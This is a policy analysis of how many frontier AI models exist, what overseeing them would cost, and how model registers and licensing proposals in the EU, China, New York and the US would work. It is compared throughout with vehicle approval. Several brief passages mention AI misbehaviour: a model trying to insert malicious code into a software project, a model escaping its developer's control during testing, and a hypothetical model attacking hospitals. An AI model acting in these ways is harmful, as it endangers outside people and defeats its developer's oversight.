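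Only two models on the list had estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is marked as speculative, which in Epoch AI's database means it could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Developers often do not publish how much computation they used, so Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores for many language models. When Epoch tested this method on models whose computation was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders counting AI models therefore have to estimate which ones belong on the list, whereas an approval authority can count its certificates.

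The number has certainly grown since. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For the higher threshold of 10²⁶, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

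If the threshold rises, the number of new designs each year stays small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a rising threshold on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts five companies at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025. At one or two runs each, they would produce five to ten new designs a year.

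Wider definitions give much larger numbers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, whether or not the model passes the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries in August and 20 more models that, in the lab's view, should have had one. That suggests about 59 models, excluding those for which enforcement starts in 2027. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, passed two million models in 2025. Most of those are small models or altered copies of other people's, but a regulator that treated every change to the weights as a new design would have to deal with all of them.

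OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about as many as there are cars in the world. The similarity is a coincidence and can't be used to estimate workload, because a weekly user is anyone who opened the service at least once in seven days, whether they asked for a recipe or left an agent running all week.

Nobody publishes a count of deployments or of running agents. A developer knows how many business customers it has, but each may have built one chatbot or fifty. It can also count downloads of its weights, but one download may lead to a thousand copies or none.

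### A simple model of the workload

A regulator's annual workload, W, measured in hours of staff time, is roughly

W = T × a + C × b + N × r + N × s × t.

T is the number of new designs in a year, and a is the hours needed to examine each. C is the number of changes to approved designs that need review, and b is the hours each review takes. N is the number of units that enter the register, and r is the staff time per entry. The regulator tests a fraction s of those units, and each test takes t hours.

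British figures give some idea of how many hours it takes to oversee cars. If 198 technical staff each work 1,600 hours a year, they spend at most about 14 hours on each certificate. The DVLA's 6,000 employees spend about six minutes on each transaction. EU approval rules require at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles, so 10.6 million new cars require at least 265 tests. The remaining numbers in the table are assumptions: 300 new types of car a year across the European Union, 40 certificates for each type, 5,000 changes that each need one certificate, and 200 hours per test.

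| Work on EU cars | Quantity | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining new types | 300 | 560 | 168,000 |
| Reviewing changes | 5,000 | 14 | 70,000 |
| Registering new cars | 10.6 million | 0.1 | 1,060,000 |
| Testing cars already on sale | 265 | 200 | 53,000 |
| Total | | | 1,351,000 |

That is the work of about 844 people, 662 of them keeping the register and 182 doing expert work. The estimate of 182 is almost certainly too low. Britain's authority alone issues more certificates than the 17,000 in this calculation, though many of them are for parts and for vehicles other than cars. The estimate also leaves out the time that manufacturers and private technical services spend on tests, which is probably much greater than the time counted here. But even if the expert work took three times as long, it would still take less time than registration.

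If Europeans bought twice as many cars of the same 300 types, registration would take another million hours, but examining the types would take no longer. Registering new cars is also only a small part of a registration agency's work, which includes recording changes of address and ownership and collecting tax every year. The DVLA covers Britain's 42.3 million vehicles, and with the same number of staff per vehicle, it would need about 36,000 people to cover the European Union's 256 million cars.

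One minute of human attention a year for each of the world's 1.55 billion vehicles would occupy about 16,000 people, and an hour each would occupy nearly a million. Governments can register all these vehicles only because almost all entries are routine and computers handle most of them. Nobody has found a comparable way to automate the examination of new designs, but there are few enough designs that this hasn't been necessary.

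### The same calculation for AI

Nearly every number for AI is a guess. The low estimate below assumes that five companies each release two frontier models a year, and that ten people take four weeks to test each model. It counts only large commercial deployments. The high estimate assumes a low computation threshold, a detailed safety case for every model, and a register that includes small businesses' chatbots. Both use the DVLA's figure of six minutes per entry and assume that one deployment in a thousand is tested.

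| Work on AI | Low estimate (hours) | High estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Examining new models | 10 × 1,600 = 16,000 | 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 |
| Reviewing changes | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 |
| Registering deployments | 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 | 10 million × 0.1 = 1,000,000 |
| Testing deployments in use | 10 × 40 = 400 | 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 2,800,000 |
| Staff | About 12 | 1,750 |

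The table shows which decisions would make oversight expensive, but it is no use as a budget because the high estimate is 144 times the low one. At £192 an hour, the expert work would cost about £3.5 million a year in the low case and £346 million in the high one. Much of the gap comes from choices that legislators and regulators would make, such as where to set the threshold, which changes to review and what counts as a deployment.

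Automation could halve the high estimate. If software reduced the staff time spent on each register entry to an average of one second, and automatic tests cleared 95% of changes without human review, registration would take about 2,800 hours instead of a million, and reviewing changes would take 20,000 instead of 400,000. The total would fall to the work of about 890 people, with 70% of it spent examining new models. Even on generous assumptions, the expert staff needed for frontier AI would number in the hundreds, more than Britain's vehicle approval authority employs but far fewer than the DVLA does.

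The result depends on registering deployments rather than individual conversations or agents. If each of OpenAI's weekly users started five conversations a week, they would start 312 billion a year, about 3,000 for every new vehicle sold worldwide. Giving each conversation one second of human attention would take 54,000 people. Software would therefore have to issue any identifier for a single conversation or agent, and people would check it only if something went wrong.

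The vehicle sampling rate doesn't carry over well to AI models either. At one test in 40,000, the low estimate would require a quarter of a test a year. Even for cars, authorities test more as the technology becomes more complicated. KBA's *Marktüberwachungsbericht 2023* (2024), the German approval authority's market surveillance report, describes the authority testing more vehicles, particularly for assisted and automated driving, and expanding its own test centre to do the work.

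### Flaws that every copy shares

This suggests that an AI regulator could be fairly small, but the calculation measures only the amount of work, not how much harm a mistake would do. If an examiner misses a fault in a car, the fault spreads only as fast as the factory builds the cars. Even large recalls cover a small share of the fleet. Auto-Medienportal, citing a study by the motoring club ADAC, reports that 2.84 million cars were recalled in Germany in 2024, 48% more than in 2023. The largest recall in the 2025 figures, for a faulty starter motor in BMWs, affected about 136,000 cars. A fault in a new version of a popular AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release.

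Suppose a million machines each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year. If they fail independently, as worn brakes do, there will be about 1,000 failures a year, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. Hospitals and insurers can plan for that many, and investigators can learn from the first few dozen. Suppose instead that all the machines share a hidden flaw, which has a one in 1,000 chance each year of making them all fail at once. The average is still 1,000 failures a year, but it now comes from a million failures in about one year out of 1,000 and none in the rest.

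Real models fall between these extremes. Many of their faults appear as a small rate of bad answers spread over many conversations, which gives the developer some warning. But a new way to bypass a model's safeguards can spread online within hours and work on every copy. Testing more copies would not help, because 265 tests of one hosted model would all examine the same design, whereas the same number of tests on cars could cover 265 designs. The regulator would do better to spend the time testing a wider range of requests.

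The hours spent on each model should therefore increase with the number of people who depend on it. The formula gives a model with a billion users the same 1,600 hours as one with a thousand. Doubling the time for the five most widely used models in the low estimate would add only 8,000 hours, or five people, which is small compared with the harm that one missed fault could do.

### Short lives and unequal hazards

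The world's vehicle fleet equals about 15 years of sales, so most cars on the road are of designs that authorities examined years ago. Frontier developers replace their models within months. Eight weeks of testing would take up nearly a third of the commercial life of an AI model that is on sale for six months, compared with about 2% for a car that is on sale for seven years. An AI regulator would also have little time between models to correct its methods and would need enough permanent staff to start on the next one straight away, whereas a vehicle authority that falls behind can catch up during a quiet year.

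The number of units is also a poor guide to danger, because AI deployments vary far more than cars do. A heavy car may do more damage than a light one in the same crash, but mass and speed limit the damage either can do. One deployment of a model might help children with spelling while another, with identical weights, manages part of an electricity network. A random sample of one deployment in a thousand would consist mostly of harmless ones. The regulator should test all of the most dangerous deployments and very few of the harmless ones, so a register entry has to include what the model is connected to as well as who runs it.

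Some dangerous models might not be in the count. A developer can improve a model's results after training by using more computation to answer each question, either letting the model reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. That is a tenth of the European threshold, so the counts of models above 10²⁵ would not include it. The number of designs to examine is therefore probably larger than any figure based on training computation alone.

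### No equivalent of kilometres driven

To judge whether oversight is working, a regulator has to compare harm with the amount of use. *German drivers drove further in 2024* (Logan) reports that vehicles registered in Germany travelled 594 billion kilometres in 2024, compared with 631 billion in 2018. Deaths on German roads fell by 15% over the same period, from 3,275 to about 2,770, but some of that fall came from people driving less. Deaths per billion kilometres fell by about 10%, from 5.2 to 4.7, which is a better measure of how much safer the roads became. The European limit for driverless taxis, one death per ten million hours, makes sense only because somebody can count the hours.

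AI has no such measure. If reported incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, the risk per use would have fallen by a third, but a regulator that could see only the incidents would think the risk was rising. The legal thresholds do not help, because they measure the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* found that the European Union's threshold, the since-revoked American threshold and the British benchmarks all omitted the computation that models use in service.

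Providers could supply some of the missing figures quite easily, because they already count tokens to bill many of their customers. But a token of poetry counts the same as a token of malicious code, and a model that became wordier would seem safer per token without being any safer. Conversations are no better as a unit, because one may last ten seconds and another may set an agent to work for a day.

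For agents, the number of actions would be more informative, with separate totals for payments, messages sent and programs run on other people's computers. Regulators could then compare providers by, for example, the number of wrongful payments per million. Counting actions would miss the harm a model can do with words alone, such as encouraging a delusion, for which hours of conversation might be a better denominator. Insurers and safety researchers similarly count crashes both per vehicle and per kilometre, because a rarely driven car can look safe per vehicle but dangerous per kilometre.

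## Registers of AI models and developers

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows exactly how many frontier models exist. A government could at least get a list by requiring developers to enter their models or themselves in an official database, called a model register. Researchers have been designing such registers since 2023, and the European Union, China and New York have each put a version into law. Most of these laws let the developer decide whether to release a model.

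### A list without a licence

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) published the first of the two main proposals, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted each country to register models near or slightly above GPT-4's level, judged by size or training computation and by capabilities. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. They would file in confidence with a secure government office, which in the United States might belong to the Department of Commerce. The European Union's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, but Hadfield and colleagues thought some commercial information deserved more protection.

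Deploying or paying to use an unregistered model would be illegal. Customers could then ask a developer for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would be penalized, at a minimum by removal from the register.

Nobody could legally use an unregistered model, so removing a model from the register would take it off the market. The office would have a power similar to withdrawing a type-approval, but could use it only when the paperwork was deficient. An approval authority can also refuse to approve a dangerous car, whereas a developer that accurately described a dangerous model would have met the register's requirements.

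Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve closer scrutiny. But a developer that never files would not appear in the register, so officials would have to find it some other way, such as through chip sales. Once they had found it, registration would help because they would only have to prove that the developer had not filed, which is much easier than proving that its model is dangerous.

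A year later, Hadfield worked out the details with three researchers from the think tank Convergence Analysis in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Cuéllar and O'Reilly also helped, so the second proposal develops the first and is not independent support for it. It explicitly rules out licensing and mandatory safety standards for now, on the grounds that tests of AI safety are too immature to enforce.

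### What developers would file

The form McKernon and colleagues designed is much longer than a vehicle registration form, but a developer already knows most of the information needed to complete it.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, registration number, emergency contact | Client lists and detailed finances |
| Model | Names of the model family and version, release date, current status, which parts are open to the public | – |
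| Scale | Total and active parameters (weights); training computation, accurate to within 10% | – |
| Training data | Number of tokens, accurate to within 5%, and broad types such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, notable innovations | Anything detailed enough to copy |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity; cloud provider, if any | Locations and full equipment lists |
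| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | – |
| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations, including successful attempts to get past safeguards | Tests the developer did not run |
| Use | Main purposes, other major uses, and how the developer monitors the model after release | – |

The main weakness is in the row on tests. Developers have to report whatever their tests find, so one that barely tests has little to report. McKernon and colleagues accepted this because they doubted that any standard test was good enough to make compulsory, and they wanted to add required evaluations later. Until then, officials could at least see which developers had not looked for a danger that their competitors had found.

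A model would qualify by passing any one of several thresholds. The general ones are 10²⁶ training operations, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data and 10¹² active parameters (those used for a typical piece of text). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model trained on 10¹⁴ tokens also passes the computation threshold if it has more than about 167 billion parameters. The data threshold adds only smaller models with unusually long training. Similarly, the size threshold adds very large models trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. A much lower threshold of 10²³ operations applies to models trained mainly on data about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make such work easier.

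Under the proposal, related models could share an entry as a "family". OpenAI's GPT-3 was originally eight models of very different sizes, and more than fifty models now go by that name. A developer would make a full submission for a new version only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, computation, data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise, it would report only the version's name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to start a new family. Developers would also check every entry twice a year.

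The 20% rule would have a loophole if officials compared each version with the one before. A developer could release ten versions, each 19% larger than the last, and end up with a model 5.7 times the size of the original without a full submission. Measuring from the last full submission would close this loophole. Developers would also be tempted to put all their models in one family to save work, so McKernon and colleagues would hold the whole family to the strictest requirements that any member triggers.

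McKernon and colleagues did not estimate the cost to developers but argued that it would be low because developers would mostly report information they already had. A hypothetical example suggests that they were right about the paperwork. Suppose a full submission takes 200 hours and a half-yearly check takes 20. A company with two new families and six old ones would spend 720 hours a year, including checks on all eight, which is less than half of one employee's time. A leak of the disclosed information, or stricter regulation based on it, would hurt the company more than the paperwork would. The government would need specialists who could tell whether a technical description was accurate, and McKernon and colleagues wanted it to employ these specialists directly to build its own expertise.

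### What other industries register

McKernon and colleagues compared their register with several existing ones. American food producers and drug manufacturers register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year in the European Union must register it under the REACH regulation, with data on its toxicity. American laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and record who has access to the pathogens. Given these examples, it looks odd that a company could train a frontier model without telling anyone.

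But governments usually combine registers of dangerous things with other controls. New drugs need approval before sale, the most worrying chemicals need special authorisation, and officials inspect the pathogen laboratories and check their employees' backgrounds. The comparison therefore gives governments more reason to register frontier models than to rely on registration alone.

The other registers also start earlier. Companies must notify the American authorities before they begin clinical trials of a drug, and must register a pesticide before they manufacture it. Reviews of a nuclear power station begin while it is being designed. McKernon and colleagues would wait until just before a model's public release, because by then the information is more reliable and developers have dropped failed experiments. They concede that a model can do harm before then, for instance if somebody steals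 it or it escapes its developer's control during testing.

The proposal would enforce registration mainly through business customers, who would face fines for using an unregistered model that should have been on the register. A public search page would show only whether a model was registered. Similar duties already exist for banks, which must verify their customers' identities, and for many American employers, which must check that new workers are allowed to work. Developers would also face fines, based on their annual turnover.

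Customers might not be able to tell why a model was missing from a register. It could be illegal or too small to qualify, and developers often keep secret the computation figures needed to tell which. A missing number plate is stronger evidence of a violation because nearly every vehicle on the road needs one. McKernon and colleagues expected large customers to demand a contractual guarantee, which would work between companies but would be little use to someone choosing a chatbot.

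They also suggested a logo for registered models. That would be a mistake without a warning, because people would probably take the logo to mean that the government had tested the model. To prevent the same confusion, American rules on medical devices treat any suggestion that registration amounts to official approval as misbranding.

### The European Union's notification and database

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate duties. The first requires developers of general-purpose models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate the total number of operations before training starts. The notification can therefore arrive months before the model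 exists, much earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, including one below the threshold. It must publish a list of designated models without revealing trade secrets. It cannot refuse a notification or delay a release by withholding approval. Since August 2026, however, it has been able to fine developers, and to restrict a model or order its withdrawal if the model turns out to pose a serious risk.

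The second duty covers systems built for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. The supplier must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. If a supplier decides that its system is not high-risk despite its listed purpose, it must register that conclusion. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go in a restricted section.

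These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is August 2028, but these systems do not need an entry in this database.

The entry includes the supplier's contact details, the system's purpose, a short explanation of how it works, and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. Convergence Analysis described the database in a 2024 review of AI registers as little more than a contact directory to accompany the Act's other requirements. The prescribed fields also omit which general-purpose model a system uses. If Birch, the hypothetical model, turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials could not search the database for the recruitment tools built on it. Officials can routinely do the equivalent search for cars because a European vehicle's registration certificate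 has a space for the type-approval number.

### Filing as approval in China

China has the oldest national register of algorithms. Rules that took effect in March 2022 require providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of starting the service. Each filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's use and a self-assessment, and is published in a short version by the regulator. The regulator has since extended the requirement to software that generates text, images, audio or video, and the public lists now have several thousand entries.

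Generative AI services for the public need a second filing, and in practice this one works as approval. The company assesses its own model and sends the provincial internet office the results, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials there try the model themselves before passing the application to the national regulator. If the model performs badly, the company has to correct it and try again, and it cannot legally offer the service to the public in the meantime.

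A 2024 technical document sets out the self-assessment. Reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The limit on refusals is sensible, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything. But a test that allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 is suited to finding common faults, and officials would learn almost nothing from it about a dangerous answer that appeared once in 10,000 requests.

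The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 700 by the end of 2025. Companies that build an app on another company's accepted model go through a simpler local procedure, much as the Alder's manufacturer can fit a headlamp that already has its own approval. Each app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The Chinese filing number is therefore the closest thing in AI to a number plate, and it links each product to its model, which the European database does not do.

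China's system shows that officials can examine hundreds of models without stopping the industry, but it is much weaker evidence that these examinations prevent disasters. Convergence Analysis judged that the register's first purpose was to align algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims, and many of the test questions concern forbidden political content. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could use a very capable model internally without filing it.

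### New York's list of developers

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and replaced most of its text a few months later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

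The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

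The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact, but it does not have to name any models. New York's register is therefore much closer to the American road-safety regulator's list of car manufacturers than to a register of cars. The office must publish the names of companies that have filed, and the Act gives it no power to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous.

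Information about models comes from other duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. That last duty extends to models used only inside the company, which neither the proposal by McKernon and colleagues nor the Chinese filing would cover.

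Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen without any known victim might have nothing to report under that heading. A car owner, by contrast, can report a theft to the police even if nobody has been hurt. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real software project in July 2026 would probably not have been a critical safety incident either, because nobody was hurt and the model was attacking outsiders, not evading its own developer's controls.

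The penalties are small for companies of this size. DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. Over a year, that comes to $365,000, or 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties and $3 million for each later one. The Act divides the office's full costs among the companies it oversees, so New York has avoided the problem that left Britain's vehicle approval authority charging the same hourly rate for 19 years.

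California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has nearly the same thresholds and duties but no register of developers. Developers send incident reports to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also requires frameworks and incident reports from the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, which the other two states do not. An auditor can discover that a developer has not followed its framework, while an official cannot learn this from the published framework alone.

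The table sets these laws beside a vehicle register.

| Register or law | What it records | When | What the public can see | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British vehicle register | One vehicle and its keeper | Before the vehicle uses the road | Make, tax and inspection status, but not the keeper's name | Yes, if the vehicle lacks the required approval |
| EU notification | One general-purpose model | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or foreseeing it | List of designated models | No, but they can restrict the model later |
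| EU high-risk database | One system and its supplier | Before sale, from December 2027 | Most entries | No |
| China, algorithms | One algorithm and its provider | Within ten working days of launch | Short description | Only if the filing is incomplete |
| China, generative AI | One public service and its model | Before launch | Name, provider and filing number | Yes, in practice |
| New York | One developer | By 1 January 2027, then every two years | Names of developers, addresses and main owners | No |
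| California and Illinois | Frameworks, model reports and incidents | Reports at release; incidents by a deadline | Frameworks and model reports | No |

None of these registers records individual copies of a model, and only China's filing for generative AI controls entry to the market the way vehicle registration does.

### Whether registration alone improves safety

The best argument for starting with a register is that governments cannot yet write good safety standards but will need evidence to write them later. In their report on the Californian law, Singer and colleagues write that legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A filing requirement costs little and is easy to change. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, similarly calls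 mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A register can also help directly in an emergency. If a model starts attacking hospitals at night, officials need the phone number of someone who can switch it off. The three contacts per developer are probably the most immediately useful part of New York's form.

The opposing argument is that information prevents harm only if someone acts on it. European officials had road measurements showing excessive diesel emissions for years before the Volkswagen scandal, and did little with them. The history of vehicle registration is not very encouraging either. Britain registered cars under an Act of 1903 but had no compulsory driving test until 1935, and by 1934 more than 7,000 people a year were dying on its roads. Most of the rise in deaths came from the growth in traffic. Number plates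 helped the police trace drivers, but they did not make cars safe enough to do without the tests and standards that came later.

Regulators have not had AI filings for long enough to settle the question. New York's first statements are not due until January. Governor Hochul announced the new office's first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. This review may matter more than the register itself because it will check what the companies have written.

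California's law has produced frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, but the state's first public summary of the incidents is not due until 2027. Singer and colleagues still list adequate reporting of serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models among the things California needs to secure.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, but nobody checks compliance in advance. By the AI Accountability Lab's count, about a third of the required summaries were missing in August 2026. If the filings had been confidential, as both register proposals recommend, only officials could have noticed the gap.

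China has the clearest record of regulators using filings for enforcement. In a spring 2025 campaign, they took action against more than 3,500 AI products, and one of the offences they looked for was operating a generative service without the required filing. The filing made enforcement quick because regulators could check whether an app had a valid number. But this worked because the regulator could keep unfiled services off the market. It is therefore evidence for registration combined with approval, and offers little evidence about a register that must accept every filing.

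There is no good evidence so far that a register on its own has made AI safer. A register is still worth having, because officials cannot test, restrict or recall models they do not know about. The danger is that legislators will think creating the register is enough and leave the office that runs it with very few staff and no power to act.

Some developers fear the opposite, that a register is only the first step towards heavy regulation. McKernon and colleagues denied that theirs was a "foot in the door", but they also listed the measures it would make possible, including licences, compulsory off switches and orders to pause development. New York is moving in that direction before its first register has taken effect. Hochul has suggested that the state could require a "kill switch", according to Spangler. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported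 that a proposed second version of the Act would give regulators more power to examine models during development, require audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limit developers' computing resources. The developers' prediction looks accurate. Whether it is a reason to oppose registration depends on whether those later measures are good, and a register should at least provide better information for judging them.

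### Secrets, thieves and outdated thresholds

Developers worry most about trade secrets. The size of a model and the details of its design could help a competitor, and a description of its training data could help copyright owners sue. Both register proposals would keep filings confidential. New York lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a fair compromise, though the Act gives DIGIT no express right to read the full version. A developer could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret, and officials might need a lawsuit or a new regulation to find out.

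Confidential filings attract thieves. In 2015 the US government's personnel office lost 22.1 million records to hackers based in China, so developers have some reason to doubt official promises of security. McKernon and colleagues would reduce the damage from a break-in by leaving out the locations of data centres and any design details that would help someone copy a model. But they would still ask developers to report successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which is information an attacker would want. Officials could instead read that material at the developer's offices, as vehicle authorities can with confidential safety analyses for self-driving cars, and record in the register only that they had seen it.

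Thresholds based on training computation go out of date, both because more models pass them every year and because better methods keep some capable models below them. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations when they published in September 2024 would need about 10²⁵ by December 2026. A developer could then match the first models that New York's threshold was meant to cover while staying well below it.

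The European Union can respond fastest, since the Commission can change its threshold without a new law and designate individual models below it. In California and New York, officials can recommend a new definition, but legislators have to adopt it. Too low a threshold is also much less of a problem for a register than for an approval system, because the registration office only receives a form for each extra model, whereas an approval authority would have to test it. This is a good reason to set the threshold for registration well below the one for examination.

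Under New York's revenue test, a well-funded start-up with a frontier model and no customers would not appear on the state's list of developers, although it would have to publish a transparency report and disclose incidents. A large company that fine-tuned somebody else's published frontier model would also be absent from the list, unless it used a frontier-sized amount of computation itself.

The last objection is that developers will have to file the same information with several states, and eventually dozens. Chip Dispatch calls this a patchwork, with incident reports due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Most of the duplication is less serious than it sounds, because the states have copied from each other. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's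 law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer can publish one framework for all three states and meet the shortest deadline everywhere.

New York's office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, provided the developer sends the office a copy. The Act has no similar arrangement for reports filed in other states, but one would be easy to add. American states recognise each other's plates, so a driver who registers a car in one state can drive it in the other forty-nine. Recognising each other's incident reports will be harder to arrange if New York adopts its second Act and the states' requirements, now nearly identical, diverge. Several bills in Congress would replace the state laws with a single federal system.

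## Government review before release in the United States

No American law lets the federal government refuse the release of a frontier model the way an approval authority can refuse a car. But in 2026 OpenAI held back a model at officials' request, and three bills in Congress would let officials require developers to do so. The bills differ mainly on whether a developer needs permission to release a model and who tests it.

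### Licensing proposals before 2026

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies developing models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To qualify, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

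These conditions concern how a company works more than what a particular model does. They resemble an audit of a carmaker's safety management more than a type-approval, and a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The federal government later became more worried about overregulation.

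Hawley and Blumenthal went further in 2025. Their new bill would have kept an advanced AI system off the market until it met safety criteria, under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). According to the bill itself, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme was also meant to give Congress the evidence it needed for later oversight. Officials would therefore have been refusing models while still learning how to judge them. Congress passed neither proposal, so the government gained no power to refuse a release.

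*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much more detailed plan, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer that wanted to train a model above a large computation threshold would first need a training authorisation. To get one, it would have to supply details of the model, a timetable, forecasts of the model's capabilities and proof of its security measures. The regulator would monitor the training. During that time, it and the developer would draw up a list of requirements for deployment and a set of experiments to show that the model met each one. If the trained model met them all, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

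The regulator could therefore block a model before training and again before deployment. Car regulators cannot forbid a company to build a prototype, which does little harm on a private test track. The plan includes a review before training because thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, long before it goes on sale.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record to support the comparison. American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, after the plan came out, an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner, although its design was not to blame. The figure also left out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's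 own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Certification has probably done a good deal to make flying safe, but the MAX shows that its value depends heavily on who does the checking.

The plan lists five difficulties. Developers might use unapproved models inside the company. The regulator would need a complete list of requirements, each specific enough for a developer to demonstrate that it has met them, and someone would have to devise a reliable experiment to test each one. Aircraft regulators worked out their own requirements over decades, partly by studying crashes. A computation threshold might send many harmless models through the process, and the process might slow American developers down.

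### Voluntary reviews in 2026

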